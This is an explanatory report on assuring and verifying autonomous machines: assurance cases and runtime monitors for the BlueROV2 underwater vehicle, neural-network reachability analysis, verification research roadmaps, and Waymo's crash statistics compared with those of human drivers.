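Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an assurance case as a diagram. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), it originated at the University of York in the 1990s, for industries such as nuclear power and traffic management. A much-simplified case for the vehicle might contain these elements:

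| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The vehicle is acceptably safe while it inspects the pipe |
| Context | Sets the conditions | Stationary obstacles, currents up to 0.3 metres per second |
| Strategy | Divides the claim into smaller ones | Argue separately about each hazard |
| Justification | Defends the strategy | The hazard analysis followed an accepted method |
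| Assumption | States what the argument takes for granted | The barriers fail independently |
| Solution | Points to evidence | Results of 350 simulations |

The diagram makes the argument easier to challenge, because a reviewer who knows that both barriers use the same sonar can reject the assumption and see which claims depend on it. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) describes Vanderbilt's design software, in which parts of the diagram link directly to models, test results and proofs.

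The BlueROV2 assurance case follows a common pattern, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). In it, the developers argue that they identified the hazards and reduced each risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". A dynamic assurance case updates the estimate of the remaining risk during operation, whereas a conventional case fixes it at design time.

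Suppose the developers accept at most 0.05 collisions an hour. The undamaged vehicle in the earlier example meets this limit, with an estimated rate of 0.01. After the thruster fault the estimate rises to 0.2, so the software marks the safety goal as invalid and sends the vehicle to the surface. The software can do this without a person reading the diagram, which matters because the vehicle may be out of contact. But the assurance case is now in effect part of the control system, so it needs assurance too.

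The updates are also limited to what the monitors measure. If the sonar fails without triggering a monitor, the estimated risk stays low and the goal remains valid.

In the car simulation, the risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, but the monitors that supply its data increased the time for each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. During a 0.217-second cycle, an underwater vehicle moving at 1 metre per second travels about 20 centimetres, while a car at 20 metres per second travels more than 4 metres.

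### Bounding a neural network's output

To verify a neural network, engineers choose a set of inputs and compute limits on its output that hold for every input in that set. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) treats the network as a mathematical function and estimates its range.

A single artificial neuron shows how this works. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose its output is

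y = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂)

where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The total is lowest when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.3, which gives −0.1. It is highest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.1, which gives 0.9. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 0.9. If the vehicle reports a pipe only when y exceeds 1, no input in these ranges can cause a report. Two calculations have covered infinitely many cases.

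In a larger network, the range of each neuron's output becomes an input range for the next layer. Software that stores only ranges doesn't record how values are related. If a later neuron subtracts y from a copy of y, the result is always zero, but the software calculates a range from −0.9 to 0.9. An overestimate never leaves out a dangerous output, though after several layers the range may be too wide to prove anything.

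Exact methods avoid this by handling the negative and positive cases of each neuron's total separately. With 64 neurons there could be 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, another instance of state-space explosion, but a narrow set of inputs usually rules out most of them. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because it may be manageable to verify a large network for tiny changes to one image but not a small network for a wide range of inputs.

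The vehicle's sonar network labels each part of an image as, for example, seabed, pipeline or another object. For a given image of a pipe, engineers can try to prove that no change in brightness up to a chosen limit would alter the labels. Such a proof doesn't cover a pipe half-buried in silt, because nobody can define the set of all images that show a pipe.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that researchers have verified the networks that label the vehicle's sonar images, but does not give the networks' size or the amount of change allowed. As of June 2026, it still lists making formal methods scalable as future work.

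### Every position the vehicle could reach

Reachability analysis applies the same idea to movement. Engineers start with every position the vehicle might occupy now, then use a model of its motion to compute every position it might occupy a moment later. They repeat this up to a time limit. If none of these positions is unsafe and the model is right, the vehicle cannot have an accident within that time.

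For example, a vehicle may know its position to within half a metre and travel at between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second. After ten seconds it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres ahead of its estimated starting point. The analysis can therefore rule out a collision during those ten seconds with a rock 14 metres ahead, but not with one 12 metres ahead.

In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020) analysed a neural network that steers a simulated inspection vehicle around an obstacle. The full simulation was too complicated to analyse, so they replaced the sonar with a small neural network and the vehicle's motion with a simpler two-dimensional model. Their system contained three networks with 184 hidden neurons in total. The vehicle had to stay more than 2 metres from the centre of a box with 1-metre sides.

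The vehicle met the requirement in three of four scenarios, including one that lasted 30 seconds. In the fourth, it started within 17 metres of the box and headed towards it. After 11 seconds, the set of its possible positions overlapped the forbidden area. Because the method overestimates that set, the result proves neither that the vehicle is safe nor that it would come too close.

Each successful proof covers an almost exact starting state, with a variation of only 0.0001 in each of the model's eight internal variables. The simplified model also differed from the original simulation by an average of about 0.6 metres in a validation test. The vehicle is 2 metres long, so if the model tracks its midpoint, the bow is 1 metre further forward, and a corner of the box is 0.7 metres from the box's centre. At the permitted distance of 2 metres, as little as 0.3 metres of water might separate the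 vehicle from the box, which is less than the average error. In one scenario the vehicle stayed at least 12 metres away, so an error of this size would not matter there.

### When the monitor must act

Reachability analysis can also run during the mission. Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes a monitor that checks whether the commanded heading could cause a collision or take the vehicle into a forbidden zone. If so, the vehicle makes an emergency stop and then rises straight to the surface. The Pentagon's working group proposed this kind of runtime assurance in 2015.

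If the vehicle moves at speed v, takes time t to react and slows down at rate b, the distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2b

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 1 second and braking of 0.2 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore act before the obstacle is 3.5 metres away.

That figure assumes perfect sonar, still water and undamaged thrusters. The following table removes these assumptions one at a time.

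| Conditions | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Perfect sonar, still water | 3.5 m |
| Sonar may overestimate the distance by 0.5 m | 4.0 m |
| In addition, a current of 0.3 m/s pushes from behind | 6.0 m |
| In addition, the vehicle has lost half its braking power | 10.3 m |

The current matters so much because it raises the vehicle's speed over the seabed to 1.3 metres per second, and braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The vehicle also has to keep thrusting against the current after it stops, or it will drift into the obstacle. The loss of braking power is also realistic, because when a horizontal thruster is badly damaged, the BlueROV2 software switches off that thruster and its partner, which halves the horizontal thrust.

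With these figures, acting at the 5-metre mark in the hazard diagram would be early enough in still water but too late in the current. A fixed limit of 10.3 metres would cover every row of the table, but the vehicle would abandon inspections because of rocks it could easily have avoided. A better monitor would adjust its limit to the condition of the thrusters, but it would need the fault detector to do that, which is itself a neural network.

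### Checking the fault detector

The fault detector compares the commands sent to the six thrusters with how fast they actually spin. Stojcsics and colleagues trained it on data from 349 simulated missions. It was right 92.6% of the time on readings held back from the same missions, but only 84.05% of the time in new missions with sharper turns.

They therefore added a monitor that accepts or rejects each answer. It measures how unusual a reading would be for the fault the network predicted, and compares this with readings held back from training. The answer's *credibility* is the share of those readings that were at least as unusual. The monitor repeats the comparison for every other possible answer, and *confidence* is one minus the highest share among them, so it is high when no alternative fits well. If 30% of the held-back readings were at least as unusual, and the best alternative scored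 2%, credibility would be 0.3 and confidence 0.98.

The software combines these into a score and rejects answers below a threshold. The team chose the formula by trying different weights on eight test sequences. The best formula gave confidence a negative weight, so higher confidence makes the software slightly less likely to accept an answer. This is odd, because the paper describes high credibility with high confidence as the preferred situation. The formula may work for reasons specific to those eight sequences.

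The paper reports that the monitor raised "recall" from 84.05% to 98.37%. The figures are consistent only if the second number is the share of the network's correct answers that the monitor accepted, so the comparison is misleading because the two percentages measure different things. The error rates are more informative. Of every 1,000 answers, about 160 were wrong. The monitor rejected 125, of which about 112 were wrong, leaving 48 wrong answers among the 875 it accepted. The error rate therefore fell from 16% to 5.5%. This is a real improvement, and much better than relying on the network's own certainty, which meant rejecting 81% of all answers at a threshold of 99%.

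When the monitor rejects an answer, the software treats the thrusters as healthy. This is reasonable for an isolated bad reading, since another arrives a second later. But if a thruster fails in a way unlike anything in the training data, the monitor may correctly reject every answer while the vehicle continues to operate as if all its thrusters worked.

The team then simulated 60 missions with damaged horizontal thrusters. The vehicle failed to finish 27 of them without the fault detector and six with it, all six after severe damage to a rear thruster. On average, the software adjusted the thrusters 2.4 seconds after the damage. The paper reports that the average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 to 1.63 metres, but the second figure leaves out the two types of fault that still ended every mission. With those included, the paper's results give an average of 1.99 metres.

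A similar monitor checks whether the side-scan sonar images resemble the training images. As the sonar images become less familiar, the vehicle first slows to its minimum speed and then stops using the network's estimate of where the pipe is. This response is more cautious than the fault detector's, because unfamiliar data changes what the vehicle does.

### What the safeguards depend on

These safeguards work only if the monitor, the fallback and the model of the environment are all correct. The collision monitor can consider only obstacles that the sonar has detected. The hazard diagram covers only stationary obstacles, not drifting nets or other vessels. If engineers allow for a current of 0.3 metres per second and the real one is 0.5, the vehicle needs 7.6 metres to stop instead of 6.0, and it may hit the obstacle even though the monitor works as designed.

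The usual fallback is to surface, which depends on the two vertical thrusters. When one of them weakens, the software cannot reduce the other to match, as it does with the horizontal thrusters, because the vehicle might then lack the power to surface. Instead, it raises an alarm and, if the warning persists, surfaces using the same faulty thrusters. The vehicle may also come up beneath a boat, so somebody has to show that surfacing is safer than continuing.

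Boeing's test aircraft could stop when its camera failed because it was on the ground, but some machines have no safe way to stop. An underwater vehicle beneath sea ice cannot surface, and if it waits, its battery will run out. Its fallback has to bring it home, which requires working sonar, navigation and obstacle avoidance. Because the fallback has to do most of the main system's work, it is not much easier to verify.

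### From the simulator to the harbour

The Vanderbilt studies tested the vehicle in simulation, and Stojcsics and colleagues left testing on a real BlueROV2 for later research. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) describes a separate project's later trials of a learned controller on a real BlueROV2 in the Pointe Rouge harbour in Marseille. The controller, which had learned by trial and error, used the vehicle's position and the distances to obstacles to choose how to move.

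The vehicle had to deal with real water and real positioning errors, which a simulator does not reproduce perfectly. But the researchers did not want to risk damaging the vehicle, so the obstacles existed only in a computer model of the harbour, and the sensors did not have to detect real ones. A cable connected the vehicle to a control station on the surface throughout.

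## What verification researchers say full autonomy still requires

Each of the underwater vehicle's safeguards covers particular dangers and depends on sensors and models that also need evidence that they work. Researchers who verify autonomous machines have met several times to work out how to close such gaps, and three groups published their conclusions in 2020, 2024 and 2026. All three want clearer requirements and evidence that stays valid as a machine and its surroundings change. The computer scientists Joseph Sifakis and David Harel, however, doubt that engineers can get from automation to full autonomy by improving their current methods.

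### Who wrote the roadmaps

The Computing Community Consortium, which helps US computer scientists set research priorities, organised the first project at the request of two groups that coordinate research across government agencies. According to slides by Ufuk Topcu, who led the project, participants listed problems at a workshop in Arlington in October 2019, discussed existing research at one in Phoenix in February 2020 and reviewed draft conclusions at one held online in July 2020. More than 100 researchers contributed, according to CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020).

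The resulting report, *Assured Autonomy* by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), shares its title with DARPA's programme but is separate from it. It covers law, privacy and education as well as engineering. Its contributors wanted a national research strategy and a network of institutes to carry out the research. They also wanted engineers to verify machines provisionally and keep checking their assumptions after delivery.

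Leahy and colleagues wrote the 2024 roadmap for a working group of the IEEE, a professional engineering association. The nine authors came from universities, Thales, Renault, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US Naval Research Laboratory, and they present the paper as the group's consensus. The roadmap covers only verification, not validation or certification.

The third roadmap appears in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report published in June 2026 on a workshop held two years earlier. Thirty specialists in formal methods and agent programming met for five days and split into three groups. Each group filled in a blank roadmap, and the report merges their answers.

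These expert judgements are good evidence that a problem was unsolved, because at least one participant would probably have known of a working method if one had existed. They are weaker evidence of how important the problem is or how long it will take to solve, and none of the three documents reports a vote or a dissenting opinion. The agreement between the three projects also counts for less than agreement between independent groups would, because their membership overlapped. Michael Fisher, who led the 2020 certification framework, took part in all three.

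Only three of the 75 people on the 2020 attendance list worked for companies, which matters because industry's priorities can differ from those of academics. Topcu and colleagues cite a survey of 132 people about education in aerospace autonomy. Academics considered machine learning the most important topic, while respondents from industry and government put more weight on safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification.

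### Uncertainty and context

Leahy and colleagues name uncertainty as one of two main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems, and by uncertainty they chiefly mean gaps in people's knowledge. Engineers often verify a model of the machine and its surroundings, but they cannot model a hazard nobody has thought of. The machine may also change its surroundings, as when a cleaning robot wets the floor and so lengthens its own stopping distance.

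The other difficulty is context, which includes the legal, ethical and social circumstances of a decision. Designers can check before delivery that a payroll program applies the tax rules, but an autonomous machine acts in circumstances its designers never saw, so whether it behaves legally depends on each decision it makes. Leahy and colleagues want engineers to turn general demands like "be legal" into testable or provable statements about behaviour.

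In the researchers' healthcare example, a machine that correctly detects that a patient needs help still has to decide how to explain this, whether to encourage the patient to take part, and whom else to involve. Engineers could write and easily test a rule that the machine must never begin treatment without recorded consent, but the machine could follow that rule and still pester a confused patient into agreeing.

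### From an accident rate to a camera

The first of the paper's five recommendations concerns requirements, and one example is a limit of one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To be 95% confident that a car meets this limit, testers would need about three million hours without an accident. That would take one car 340 years of continuous driving. A thousand cars could do it in about four months, but they would be on the road before anyone had verified them.

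Engineers usually avoid this by deriving separate requirements for the sensors, controller and brakes, but that derivation can go wrong. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, missed 3.2% of pedestrians in single images. Suppose a car with the same error rate meets one pedestrian an hour and hits them only if it misses them in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of a collision in a given hour is 0.032⁵, or about one in 30 million, well within the limit.

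A person hidden by an umbrella in one image is probably hidden in the next one too. If one pedestrian in 1,000 carries an umbrella that always hides them from the software, the car will have an accident every 1,000 hours, even though the camera meets its own requirement. The derivation linking the camera's error rate to the accident rate wrongly assumes that errors in successive images are independent, so Leahy and colleagues want methods for verifying such derivations.

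Their second recommendation, on semantics, concerns results that engineers express in different terms, such as a percentage of images for a camera and a distance for brakes. Suppose tests show that the camera reliably detects pedestrians within 40 metres, and a proof shows that the car stops in time if the camera detects a pedestrian at 50 metres. Both results are correct, but together they don't show that the car will stop in time, because the camera might miss a pedestrian who is more than 40 metres away.

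Engineers could expose this mismatch by writing down what each part assumes and guarantees, an approach *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also favours. They would still have to decide how confident to be in the whole car when one part has a proof and another has a thousand successful tests. The 2026 report lists this as an open question.

### What to do when the brakes weaken

The third recommendation concerns operating envelopes, the conditions in which a machine can work as intended. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects that a vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as it should. The vehicle could then brake earlier, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions, but choosing between these responses requires more than the monitor.

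Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its maximum deceleration falls from 7 to 5 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, its stopping distance rises from 29 to 40 metres. The monitor measures the same loss of braking whether the road is wet, the brake pads are wearing out or brake fluid is leaking. On a wet road, the car could reasonably leave a longer gap, or slow to 17 metres per second and stop within 29 metres again. If the pads are wearing out, the stopping distance will keep growing. If fluid is leaking, the next attempt to brake may fail completely, so the car should stop now, though preferably not in a tunnel.

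Monitoring also needs to distinguish between a car that has left its operating envelope and one that has a faulty model of that envelope. A car designed for dry roads should get off the road if it encounters ice. If it brakes badly on a dry road, the conditions are suitable but its model of its own brakes is wrong, and every stopping distance it calculates will be too short. Leahy and colleagues point out that existing monitoring methods were not designed to tell these cases apart.

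A sensible response therefore requires a diagnosis. The fourth recommendation is for new techniques to verify software that plans, diagnoses faults and develops responses. Diagnosis may itself require the car to act, such as by braking gently on an empty stretch of road to learn more about the fault, and engineers would have to verify that this test is safe.

Familiar measures of software quality, such as code coverage (the share of a program's code that the tests have run), also become less useful. Tests could run every line of a robot's route planner and still miss that its map shows a door where there is a wall. Leahy and colleagues want comparable measures for the models that such software relies on.

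Their fifth recommendation is to present assurance arguments in several forms, each suited to its readers, who include regulators, insurers, users and bystanders as well as developers. For a car with weakened brakes, a passenger might need to know only that it is safe at lower speeds, while a developer would need the test results behind that claim.

### Milestones from 2026 onwards

The 2024 workshop participants began with how engineers should organise the software. One established design is the MAPE-K loop, named after its steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and the knowledge they share. On an underwater vehicle, the software could monitor the battery, analyse whether the charge will last, plan a shorter route and carry it out. The shared knowledge would include the map and the battery's capacity.

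MAPE-K loops help a machine adapt to new conditions, while belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose between goals and keep a readable record of their reasons. In a combined design, the loop might detect that the battery is too weak for the whole mission, and the agent would decide which stretch of pipe to leave out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a version in which the loop can change the agent's plans, which makes verification harder. If the corridor robot's four plans had all passed model checking and the loop added a fifth, the model checking would have to be redone.

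Combining the two designs is the first milestone on the roadmap.

| Order | Milestone | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPE-K loops combined with BDI agents | Machines that adapt and pursue goals within one design |
| 2 | Fully verified neuro-symbolic systems | Proofs about both neural networks and explicit reasoning |
| 3 | Specification frameworks | A shared language for developers, regulators and software tools |
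| 4 | A verified robotics framework with mature tools | Verified components for sensing, planning and movement |
| 5 | Self-verifying systems | Machines that check themselves during operation and adapt or fail safely without outside help |

A separate schedule in the report lists more modest products for the first ten years: benchmark case studies, standard terminology, scoring rubrics and templates for evidence. Tools for generating monitors and reusable patterns for assurance cases come in the following decade. The schedule puts self-verifying systems, certified neuro-symbolic autonomy and broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away.

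The order of the milestones only loosely matches the schedule. Verified neuro-symbolic systems come second on the roadmap, but certified ones are among the last items on the schedule. Certification may well take many years longer than proof, but the report doesn't explain the gap or how the participants estimated any of the dates. Leahy and colleagues ordered their own recommendations but gave no dates, because progress is likely to vary widely between industries.

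### Who verifies the verifier?

A dynamic assurance case, like the underwater vehicle's, updates an estimate of risk during a mission. Leahy and colleagues imagine a more ambitious "self-reverifying" machine, which would detect changes in its behaviour or surroundings and then run new simulations or tests to check whether it was still fit for use. They add that somebody would have to verify the software that does this. If a second program did so, that program would need verification too.

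Engineers can sometimes end this chain. If the reverifier produces a mathematical proof, it can write out every step for a small, separate program to check. Engineers then need to trust only that program, which they can examine before delivery and leave unchanged afterward.

However, a proof checker cannot establish whether the assumptions are true. If the robot from the stopping-distance theorem reverifies itself on a wet floor but still assumes its dry-floor braking power, it could pass 10,000 simulations and then hit the wall. Running more simulations doesn't help because they all use the same wrong braking power.

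A reverifier doesn't have to be perfect, but even a low error rate can let many dangerous updates through across a fleet. Suppose a machine updates itself 100 times a year, 5% of the updates are dangerous, and the reverifier approves 1% of the dangerous ones. One machine would accept a dangerous update every 20 years on average. A fleet of 1,000 machines that learn separately would accept about one a week. To measure that 1% error rate, developers would need examples of dangerous updates that resemble future ones.

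Leahy and colleagues suggest that the machine could instead alert its users when it becomes less reliable. This ends the regress with a person, but brings back some of the supervision that full autonomy was meant to remove. An attacker could also alter the reverifier so that it approves anything. Topcu and colleagues considered security a precondition for assurance and thought that attackers were innovating faster than defenders.

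### When a machine may replace a person

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that automation does not gradually turn into autonomy. In their account, an autonomous machine must perform five functions: perceive its surroundings, build a model of the situation, choose compatible goals, plan how to achieve them, and manage its knowledge, which may include forming new concepts. A thermostat needs none of these functions, and a driver-assistance system can leave much of this work to the driver. Improving such a system therefore won't necessarily produce a machine that can do the driver's part.

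In a 2019 lecture, Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, explained when people should trust a machine with a task. Douglas (2019) reports in *Joseph Sifakis discusses autonomous systems at HLF 2019* that he compared the machine's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to behave as expected despite mishaps, with criticality, meaning how severely an error would affect the task.

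A simple automated machine may take over a task if it is trustworthy enough for how critical the task is. A weekly failure may be acceptable in a robot vacuum cleaner but is clearly unacceptable in a flight-control system. Sifakis adds that autonomous machines taking over complex and critical tasks must also be able to work harmoniously with people.

This is a useful way to compare tasks, but criticality should include harm to outsiders. If a drone injures a bystander but still delivers its parcel, it has completed its task, so the injury would hardly count on a literal reading of Douglas's definition.

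Sifakis and Harel doubt that rigorous development can give engineers as much confidence in autonomous systems for the most critical tasks as they have in aircraft. They cite a failure rate for aircraft of one per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing alone would require about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one machine. They conclude that engineers should probably limit their ambitions for total autonomy and divide the work between people and machines.

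Decisions have to be divided well between people and the autonomous system. Sifakis and Harel consider it very risky to rely on a driver to supervise an autopilot, because the driver may lack the time or information to take over. It would be safer to give people decisions that can wait, such as whether a vehicle should set out in bad weather.

They also expect people always to question the use of machines for highly critical tasks, even if the machines become as trustworthy as humans. They worry most that machines will replace people who can answer for their decisions. Losing that accountability would be serious, but it has to be weighed against safety. If a machine caused half as many deaths as a human operator, keeping the human would preserve accountability, but twice as many people would die.

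One of their supporting arguments is now out of date. In 2022 they cited poor progress in analysing the meaning of language as a sign of how far machines were from human understanding, but language models have improved greatly since then. Better understanding might help a car avoid errors like the one they mention, where an autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Developers would still need evidence of how often such errors occur.

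### Proof, testing, architecture and regulation

All four documents describe learned components as hard to verify, recommend a mixture of methods, and state that evidence gathered before delivery is not enough. They differ mostly in emphasis, but they disagree about how much can be proved.

| | Topcu and colleagues, 2020 | Sifakis and Harel, 2022 | Leahy and colleagues, 2024 | *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, 2026 |
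|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Possible for some parts; statistical evidence for neural perception | Possible for parts, not for the whole system | Useful where possible, often on a model | Eventually covers learned and symbolic parts together |
| Testing | Proofs should reduce the amount needed | With simulation, the only realistic way to assess the whole | Simulation helps when real tests could cause harm | One source of evidence; how much is enough remains open |
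| Architecture | Limit the influence of parts that are hard to verify | Learned perception, model-based decisions and a trusted backup | No preferred design | MAPE-K and BDI as leading examples |
| Regulation | Calculated risks, without shutting out small firms | Independent standards; self-certification only as a stopgap | Outside the paper's scope | New standards, and time to convince regulators |

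Sifakis and Harel base their case against proving whole-system properties on the interactions between machines. Four cars may each obey the right-of-way rule at a junction and still wait for one another forever, so proofs about each car separately would not reveal the problem. They also cite mathematical results showing that no general algorithm can verify every system with an arbitrary number of interacting parts.

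Those results don't justify the conclusion that such verification is "not feasible". No algorithm can verify every system, but a proof about a particular one may still be possible. For example, engineers might prove that a specific junction rule never leaves cars stuck, however many arrive. Proving anything similar about a whole city would be much harder, because nobody has a complete model of its drivers, pedestrians and weather.

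Testing is also difficult, as Sifakis and Harel acknowledge, because a million simulated miles on an empty road reveal less than a few miles of busy junctions. They suggest grouping situations that should satisfy the same properties and testing one from each group. This could save a great deal of work, but testers could miss a failure if they grouped situations that differ in an important way. This could easily happen. Sifakis and Harel themselves regard weather as irrelevant to checking basic traffic rules, although the following distance that Britain's Highway Code recommends depends on the weather.

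The 2026 report is closer to the verification researchers' position than its roadmap suggests. Its contributors find the clearest successes in controlled places such as closed factories and warehouses. They ask whether AI should sometimes be limited to tasks that aren't safety-critical, and warn that engineers may make a machine safe by restricting it so much that it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

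### What researchers were still asking for in 2026

In 2026, researchers still wanted several things called for in 2020: requirements that engineers can test, ways to combine evidence about separate parts of a system, shared benchmarks, assurance that continues after delivery, and certification suited to machines that learn.

Researchers have made progress on some of these requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a competition that compares tools for verifying neural networks on common benchmarks. But it treats the step from a verified network to a guarantee about the whole machine as unsolved, and it still lists benchmark case studies for autonomous systems as work for the next ten years. It also notes that industry does not regularly use some useful techniques that academics know well. More research alone won't fix that, because companies also need usable tools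 and a reason to adopt them.

Topcu and colleagues identified a further obstacle in 2020, which is that nobody should deploy autonomous machines widely without good evidence, but some of that evidence can come only from wide use. They thought regulators could help by allowing carefully judged risks. Staged approval, as in the Pentagon's guidebook, is one way to do this, but people sharing the road with the first vehicles would bear the risk before anyone knew how large it was.

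## Driverless cars: from a supervising driver to none

Topcu and colleagues expected that some evidence about autonomous machines could come only from wide use. Such evidence now exists for one fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had covered 271 million miles in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026 with nobody in the driver's seat. Researchers can compare its cars with human drivers on most kinds of injury crash, but not yet on deaths.

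### The edge of the operational design domain

Many new cars can steer and brake by themselves on a main road while the driver watches. If snow hides the lane markings, the driver is supposed to notice and take over, so the system can be useful even if its designers never worked out what it should do in snow. A car without a driver has to detect that it is leaving its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in, and then reach a safe state, usually by stopping or pulling over.

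Waymo's cars are one level below full autonomy because they need no driver but work only in specified conditions. According to Quartz (2026), they travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it operates get no appreciable snow. Its driverless cars also stayed off freeways until the end of 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas happened on freeways.

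A company can widen the domain as it gathers evidence, or narrow it again. Waymo later added freeways, then paused freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, so in that city, at least, the company acted before any such crash.

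### A driver who only watches

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long people need to resume driving. They put 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour and sometimes prompted them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. One driver who had not been reading took almost 26 seconds.

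At that speed, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Nothing urgent was happening in the simulator, so some drivers probably took their time. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still not understand what is going on.

These drivers also received a request for help. Software that doesn't detect its own mistake won't issue one. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver on board. US crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

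Better software can make this problem worse. A driver who has to take over every 100 miles has good reason to pay attention. If the car needs help only every 10,000 miles, a typical driver may have to take over once a year, with little practice and no warning.

### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. The reasoning is the same as for random tests of software, with miles in place of tests. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile and every mile carries the same risk, the probability of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). For confidence C that the true rate is no higher than r, this probability must be at most 1 − C, so the distance needed is

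m = −ln(1 − C) / r

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND study's figure that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The figure is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the US rate for human drivers at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

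The formula applies only to a test with no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A car with half the human death rate would probably fail the original test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability could take billions of miles, and that developers also needed other methods.

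The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble future miles and that the software does not change. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two safety reports, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). These reports cover periods ending three months apart, so even at this pace a single version of the software would need about 16 months to reach 275 million miles, and developers release new versions much more often. Most updates probably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so miles driven on older versions still provide some evidence of its safety, but nobody can calculate exactly how much.

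### Waymo's record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles of driving. To estimate how many injury crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in each area, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the streets where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

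Waymo takes the crash data for its own cars from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to anyone involved. The ranges in the table are calculated from these counts, assuming for simplicity that the human figures are exact.

| Crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
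| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo's researchers had earlier published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a wider range of 87% to 99%. The miles added since then have mainly made the estimate more precise.

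Rear-end collisions now account for nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably runs into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless Waymo from behind and only two in which the Waymo hit the vehicle in front. Better software may do little to prevent Waymo's cars from being hit from behind, unless they brake in ways that surprise people.

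### An independent check

Companies reported trivial bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. To account for this, Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the door. After removing cases that didn't qualify, such as those on private property, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the rest.

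Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% range: 60% to 75%). Crashes known to have injured someone were 81% less frequent. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

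This is good support for Waymo's claim, because the researchers were independent and sorted the crashes by a different method. But they still relied on Waymo's published mileage and its descriptions of the crashes. Their sample was also too small for some comparisons. It included only three crashes with cyclists. The resulting rate is 19% higher than for human drivers, but the uncertainty range runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

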